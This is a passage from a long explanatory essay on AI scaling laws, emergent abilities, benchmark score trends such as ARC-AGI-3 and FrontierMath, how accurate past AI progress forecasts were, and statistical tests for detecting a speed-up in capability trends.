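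Two later studies found that this mattered little. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time. On one dataset, the exponent for model size started at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's group found before adjusting it to 0.73.

- It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the model's last layer.
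- It fell to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, an early period in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan's fixed warm-up was so long that small models needed extra data just to get through it.
- Matching the learning-rate reduction to each run, as Hoffmann's group had proposed, gave only 0.57.
- Tuning the training settings separately for each model size gave 0.50, without any reduction in the learning rate.

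Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. This hardly matters in a large model. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up under 0.3% of a model with 70 billion other parameters, but about half of one with 10 million and over 80% of one with a million. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's law over that range and left out the embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The resulting relation was not a true power law, but a straight line fitted it well enough to make it look like one.

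The two studies disagree about how much the training settings contributed, but both trace much of the error to parts of the model that matter less as it grows. Nothing about language models changed between 2020 and 2022. The line fitted the small models well but was wrong for large ones, and companies used a lot of computing power on oversized models before anyone noticed. The broader prediction, that more computing power would steadily lower the loss, proved correct.

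### Emergent abilities

Users care about what a model can do, and they can't predict from a smooth fall in the loss when it will be able to add three-digit numbers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size.

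Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of success is p^50:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
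| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |

The error per step falls by about a factor of three each time, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale. Someone who looked only at whole tasks would see a model that can't do them, and then one that usually can. They might also miss the early progress, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 problems in a test.

Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, and most of the jump disappeared. Using more test problems, they also found that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. By choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, they could also make ordinary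 image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

This explains many of the curves well, but for someone who needs all 50 steps, the jump from 0.5% to 61% is real. A computer program, for example, may be useless if one line is wrong. A smoother measure helps forecasters who know in advance which one to use and how it relates to success on the whole task. OpenAI did this for some of GPT-4's coding ability by predicting the average logarithm of its success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

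Some jumps remain even when the scoring is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracks models of several sizes during training. On some tests, including school maths problems and a broad exam called MMLU, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The threshold was about the same for small and large models, and it remained under smoother scoring. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) reports an abrupt change inside models early in training, when they develop a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences and, within a short time, get much better at using earlier parts of a text.

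A loss curve can be smooth even when particular abilities change suddenly. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so an ability that affects few of them can appear quickly without changing the average much.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that scaling up AI models was producing disappointing gains. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, had plateaued. Many readers concluded that AI progress was hitting a wall, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that there was no wall.

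The scaling laws themselves predict smaller gains for the money. In Kaplan's results, ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, a company that has spent $10 million pays another $90 million for that improvement, and one that has spent $1 billion pays another $9 billion. The supply of data was a more specific worry. Under Hoffmann's recipe, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires ten times as much text, and Sutskever told a conference that December that there is only one internet.

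OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 37% on the AIME, a US high-school maths competition, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost far less to use. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. They also do better when given longer to work before answering.

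The evidence for this new driver was already public during the debate about the wall. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it published charts showing that maths scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of that used for each answer. The news reports mentioned this approach as the companies' way forward. A reader who remembered only the headline mistook the limits of one method for the end of progress, like someone who concluded from the limits of propellers that aircraft would stop getting faster.

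Pre-training also kept working. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts it among four drivers of progress that have all continued to work, along with reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and the software that lets models act as agents. The reports of late 2024 were right that pre-training had become expensive, but they give little support for the broader claim that progress was ending. Whether reasoning models also sped up progress is a separate question.

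### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

AI systems have made some of their largest jumps on two tests where they at first scored almost nothing. One is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, of which Tier 4 is the hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

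The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the best model of 2025 had deserved credit for all of them, it would have scored under 50%.

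ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published these scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026):

| Date (2026) | Best model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
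| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. That harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of the game. The foundation compares models by their scores on its standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The difference between the two scores therefore comes from the change of harness, not from progress over time.

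The last column of the table gives the log-odds of a score s, log(s/(1 − s)). In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log-odds equal α × (C − D), so they rise in a straight line as capability C rises, while the percentage follows an S-curve. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Todd admits that he used to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it was a doubling.

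The apparent acceleration in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes mostly from measuring them in percentage points. On that scale, scores rose by 30 points in about four months and then by another 33 in six weeks. In log-odds, they rose by 4.5 and then by 1.4, or about one unit a month in both periods. Three scores from two companies can't establish a steady rate, and the test also rewards players for needing fewer moves, so its score is not purely a success rate.

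Tests also differ in α, which sets how strongly their scores respond to capability. If α is 5, a gain of one unit of capability can raise a score from 8% to 92%, so even slow, steady progress can move it across most of the scale in a short time. Near the top of the scale, the measurement becomes very coarse. On the 43 problems of Tier 4, going from 41 correct answers to 42 adds 0.7 to a model's log-odds, as much as raising its score from 2% to 4%.

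## How far off have AI forecasts been, and in which direction?

Forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, with a number and a date, are a better test of whether a jump in a test score was predictable than opinions given afterward. Once the score has jumped, it is easy to claim that anyone could have seen it coming, or that nobody could.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters won money for predicting AI test scores. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school maths competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and around 50% by mid-2025, which Steinhardt thought was bold. In the last days of June 2022, Google announced a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected. They also underestimated progress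 on MMLU, a broad exam, predicting a score of 57% when the best model reached 67.5%. But they overestimated how quickly image-recognition models would get better at resisting deliberately altered pictures.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked 169 people about dangers to humanity and about nearer events that could test their judgement. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

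| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035, about ten years too late, and the median expert expected it in 2030, about five years too late.

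The superforecasters and experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress on carbon capture and hydrogen. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, respectively, but it cost $7.50.

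Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm that continued the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

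### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (computer scientists, people in the industry, economists and think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts disagreed widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

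Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but were also too slow:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard coding problems, end of 2026 | Todd 23%; most others lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
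| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%; most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most people 3 hours; Todd 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

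Other sources support the direction of these errors, but not every number. For LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, not 53%, which still matched the median forecast for 2030. The problems change every quarter, so the 33% and 53% figures may come from different problem sets.

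However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model with an independent 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the record is the highest score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. The same reader noted that earlier models had each solved at most one problem but had together solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. This result alone is much weaker evidence of a five-year error than it seems from the percentages.

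Todd's figure of 40% on FrontierMath agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%. His figure of 94% is harder to compare with his forecasts because Epoch corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, after he made the forecasts. But the record on the original problems had passed his forecast of 32% a year early.

Todd's claim about the groups also needs some care, because the institute found that experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Medians also don't show the spread within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure.

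The largest error may be one that can't be scored yet. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open maths problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million dollars offered for each. Todd gave such an achievement a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, which looks less wrong, but that question also counted AI that "substantially" assisted a human solver.

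A few LEAP questions have no measured outcome and are resolved by what the panellists later conclude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed the answers to one of these questions, and the institute corrected it after readers noticed the error.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already thought AI was moving fast did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025, with the gains also converted to log-odds, as with the ARC-AGI-3 scores:

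| Test | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Overall, the forecasters expected about four-fifths of the progress that models made on these tests. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting twice the actual amount, and underestimated it on Cybench, expecting only about half. Their error in log-odds was almost twice as large on Cybench as on SWE-bench Verified.

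Their error on revenue was larger. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. About half of this error came from an outdated starting point. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from the previous August, when the true total was nearer $6.4 billion. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while the forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

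Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy likewise had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risk. These results give little reason to trust someone's view of the 2030s just because they were right about 2025.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The scenario contained many numbers, so the group could later grade its own predictions. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace.

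Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged over categories because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 49 months and happen in spring 2029.

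The worst miss was again on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as expected. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error.

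Todd cites a later estimate by the same group that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace. He also put Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. So *AI 2027* was too fast overall but came closer than most forecasts. It presented its scenario as the single most likely course of events, although its authors' median dates were later.

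Todd found that the heads of AI companies made a similar error. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Their boldest forecasts are still unresolved. For example, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

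Some individuals were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that a model would score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2%.

### Forecasters who erred in both directions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies might greatly expand reinforcement learning and get much larger training runs to work. That would have made a time horizon of eight hours by August plausible, but GPT-5 reached about three hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and he expected time horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years.

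At that rate, the record would have been a little over six hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours. This suggests that Greenblatt had corrected too far, but doesn't prove it, because the estimate's wide interval includes six hours.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, also went from forecasting too high to forecasting too low. In the AI Digest survey, which she answered in December 2024, her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every test. FrontierMath was the exception, because a week later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from about 2% to 24%. She also made the January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

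By February she thought this forecast was much too low, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She did not take the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. Her retraction reflects a change of opinion rather than a measured error, because METR's suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons of 24 or 100 hours.

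Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. According to Planned Obsolescence, the top score was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted it would be 169 in December. By November it was 174, so it had already risen a third more than she expected for the whole year.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to help read scans, but they also employ more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training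 places in 2025.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AI has come much closer to fulfilling that narrower prediction. But his advice to stop training people made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job. Radiologists also examine patients, decide which scans to order and discuss results with other doctors. Following his advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse.

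Carmakers made similar promises. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, but it had not done so when it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla started a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car. The forecasts were more wrong about how soon the technology would spread than about whether it could exist. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but took several more years to expand to a handful of cities.

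Demonstrations encouraged this error because they test so few miles. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and has to get to one every million miles before a company can sell it. A passenger on a ten-mile ride has a 99% chance of seeing no mistake. But the car still needs a thousandfold improvement, which would take ten years if its reliability doubled every year.

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* wrote that Musk had put full autonomy about a year away almost every year from 2015 to 2025. The same reader found it suspicious that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put human-level AI two to three years away on two occasions 20 months apart. One repeat is weak evidence against a forecaster, as with the people who kept putting AI twenty years away. Musk's record is stronger evidence, because even if he had meant only a 50% chance each time, the chance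 of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

### Causes that forecasters name

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow largely because he forecast a pace between two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Epoch AI now estimates that its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, but few of the data points behind that estimate existed in early 2025.

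A forecaster in March 2025 wants to predict time horizons at the end of 2026, 21 months away. The horizon will grow by a factor of 8 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 38 if it doubles every four months. A forecast midway between the two on a logarithmic scale is growth by a factor of 17. This forecast will be too low by a factor of about 2.2 if the fast trend lasts, and too high by the same factor if the slow one returns.

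A forecaster who finds the two trends equally likely can reasonably choose the middle, because that minimizes the worst possible error. If the forecast then turns out too low, that is partly bad luck. But it would be a mistake to keep choosing the middle after new data have made one trend more likely, or to give a narrow range around 17 when the most likely values are near 8 and 38.

Todd's other explanation is that he read percentages as if they were linear. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who adds two points a year expects 12% four years later. With steady gains in log-odds, the score would be 42%. Near the top of a scale, the same habit makes forecasts too high. After a rise from 70% to 80% in a year, a straight line reaches 100% in two more years, but steady gains in log-odds reach only 92%.

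Epoch AI found different mistakes in the reasons people gave in the AI Digest survey. Some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low did not extrapolate at all and just called the test hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to jump to about 90% because tests often saturate quickly once models reach the steep part of the S-curve. That rule usually works, and Epoch could not fully explain why it failed here.

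80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) suggests that expectations for 2025 were also high because people hoped models trained to reason about maths and code would become good at working on their own without special training for it. This happened less than people had hoped, if at all. The article also notes that part of the gain in reasoning came from letting models think for much longer. Similarly, Greenblatt suspected that the fast growth in time horizons in 2025 was a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to the older, slower rate.

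### Bias or one fast period?

If forecasters consistently underestimate progress, it makes sense to correct for this by expecting more progress than they do. But if one unusually fast period surprised them, the correction will make forecasts worse as soon as that period ends.

The number of misses proves less than it seems to, because the questions are correlated. A better model raises scores in maths, coding and reading together, and brings in more revenue. If n questions have errors with the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

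n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8.

If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four outcomes occurring at about one in 32,000, and the only sensible conclusion would be that their judgement was badly off. If the outcomes tend to occur together, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely one. That would still be an embarrassing result, but a good forecaster will occasionally have one like it.

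Errors in separate periods are better evidence of bias than errors on separate questions. Generalist forecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2021–22, on all four AI questions in 2022–25, and on most of the LEAP questions Todd scored for 2025–26. If they had been equally likely to err in either direction in each period, the chance of underestimating progress all three times would be one in eight. This is weak evidence of bias, and the periods aren't fully independent, because one long acceleration could have affected all three.

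The median forecast for the arrival of human-level AI also moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between consecutive rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they could make it now. A long series of shifts in one direction would therefore suggest bias, but a single large shift could be a reasonable response to surprising news. Sarma and colleagues add that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to tell how well calibrated anyone is.

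The findings of a retrospective also depend on when it is written. Greenblatt wrote his in August 2025, after months that had disappointed him, and Todd wrote his in October 2026, after a run of records. If Todd had scored forecasts in August 2025, he might have found that the optimists had predicted faster progress than occurred.

Forecasters' errors differed even for the same year and the same AI models. For 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted slower progress on coding than occurred, the AI Digest respondents were roughly right on average, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. A correction that improves one of these forecasts would make another worse, so adjusting an AI forecast requires knowing who made it.

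Extrapolating a measured trend makes a forecast depend less on the forecaster's outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated AI's own skill at forecasting. It measured skill with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.102, 0.015 better than a year earlier and 0.017 behind superforecasters. At that pace, models would catch up in about 14 months. The institute itself projected November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

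The institute announced in July 2026 that models had probably reached parity, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). It meant that the difference between the two scores was no longer statistically detectable. That happens before the scores actually meet, so the trend may have been off by less than four months.

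## Can data show that a trend is changing?

Todd's forecasts were too low partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the recent speedup in progress would last. Statistical tests can help answer such questions. The main difficulty is that two lines always fit a set of points at least as well as one, even if the trend hasn't changed.

### Tests for a structural break

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. Imagine an analyst who has scores for 12 AI models and suspects that progress changed on a certain date. The analyst fits one straight line to all 12 points, and then fits separate lines to the points before and after that date. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and S₂ is the sum around the two lines, the test statistic is

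F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

where n is the number of points. The top half is the improvement in fit for each of the two extra parameters, and the bottom half is roughly the average squared error that remains. If S₁ is 3.0 and S₂ is 1.2, F is 6. If the trend had not changed, random errors would produce an F that large only about 2.6% of the time.

That percentage is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Usually nobody knows the date, so the analyst calculates F for every possible date and takes the largest value, called sup-F. Testing many dates makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but the analyst still needs a higher threshold. In large samples, the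 5% threshold for F is 3.0 if the date was fixed in advance, and about 5.9 if the analyst scans all dates except those in the first and last 15% of the record. With only a few points, it is safer to simulate thousands of series that have no break, scan each one, and count how often the largest F reaches the observed value.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) handles the problem with a penalty for each parameter:

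BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

Here S is the sum of squared errors, k is the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. In the example, fitting two lines instead of one reduces the first term by 12 × ln(3.0/1.2), or 11.0. The three extra parameters, two for the second line and one for the break date, add 3 × ln 12, or 7.5. The BIC is therefore 3.5 points lower with the break than without it.

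All these calculations assume that the errors are independent. Farmer and Lafond found that this isn't true of technology costs, where a year of unusually slow or fast progress tends to be followed by another like it. A few fast years in a row can then look like a new trend, so the tests will produce too many false positives.

A more direct check is to fit each line to the early data only and see which one predicts the later data better. Extra parameters don't automatically improve these predictions and often worsen them. However, the analyst has to wait for the later data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a check that uses METR's trend in older models to predict the horizons of newer ones, and notes that this can't validate the future path. The paper also leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR's rule requires. This removes unreliable measurements, but they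 are also the highest ones, so the recent trend may look flatter than it was.

### The faster trend since 2024

METR's time horizons doubled every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. The seven-month figure includes the faster period, so horizons took longer than seven months to double before 2024. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled about every three and a half months, but warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

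The imprecision could create a false speed-up if it mostly raised the estimates for new models. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons more than older ones, which lowered the recent ones by up to 20%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' estimates by only 5–10%. The speed-up remains even with the lower figure. From o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, the record grew 18-fold by February 2026 using the published figure, doubling every 3.4 months, or 11-fold using the lower figure, doubling every 4.1 months.

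The scale itself could also make the trend look steeper. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and the record was passing through that range around when the trend seems to have steepened. But they also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's curve therefore seems to follow ability well even where the conversion into minutes is poor, so the scale is probably not the main cause of the speed-up.

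Ho and colleagues searched their own capability scores for a break and found one in April 2024, when progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold of two for detecting a speed-up. When they tested the method on simulated data, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models sped up and the noise was moderate. But it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the series that had none, on average. At that false-positive rate, a positive result can raise the odds of a real speed-up by a factor of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

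### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

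For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a line that could have one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen over time, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released before a cut-off, which was January 2024 for METR's horizons, and measured its errors over the next six months. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. They also ran the comparison with daily values filled in between releases, because companies that release models more often can appear to progress faster.

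On three of the four measures, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study supports a faster trend but does not establish the exact rate or whether the rate is still rising.

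WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies may not have trained them for. But it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up are also less independent than they look, because they use many of the same models and mostly test programming and maths. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

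### When did the trend change?

The estimated date of the speed-up doesn't quite fit the explanation that reasoning models caused it. A line with one bend, fitted to METR's record-setting models, bends in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September. The date also depends on which models the fit includes. Repeating the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, gives a median date of late April 2024. The bend comes before late February 2024 in a quarter of these fits, at the start of 2023 or earlier in one in twenty, and after mid-May 2024 in hardly any.

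Part of the gap may come from the method, which fits a line that can bend but can't jump. Suppose the old trend rose by one unit a year, and reasoning models brought a sudden gain of half a unit followed by growth of two units a year. If we extend the new line backwards, it meets the old one half a year before the jump. A fit that allows only a bend will therefore tend to date the change too early.

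Reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several models without reasoning also seem to be on the faster trend. Companies may have started using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before anyone released a reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time. Epoch AI adds that several related changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so dates alone can't separate their effects.

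### TasteVal and a possible break in December 2025

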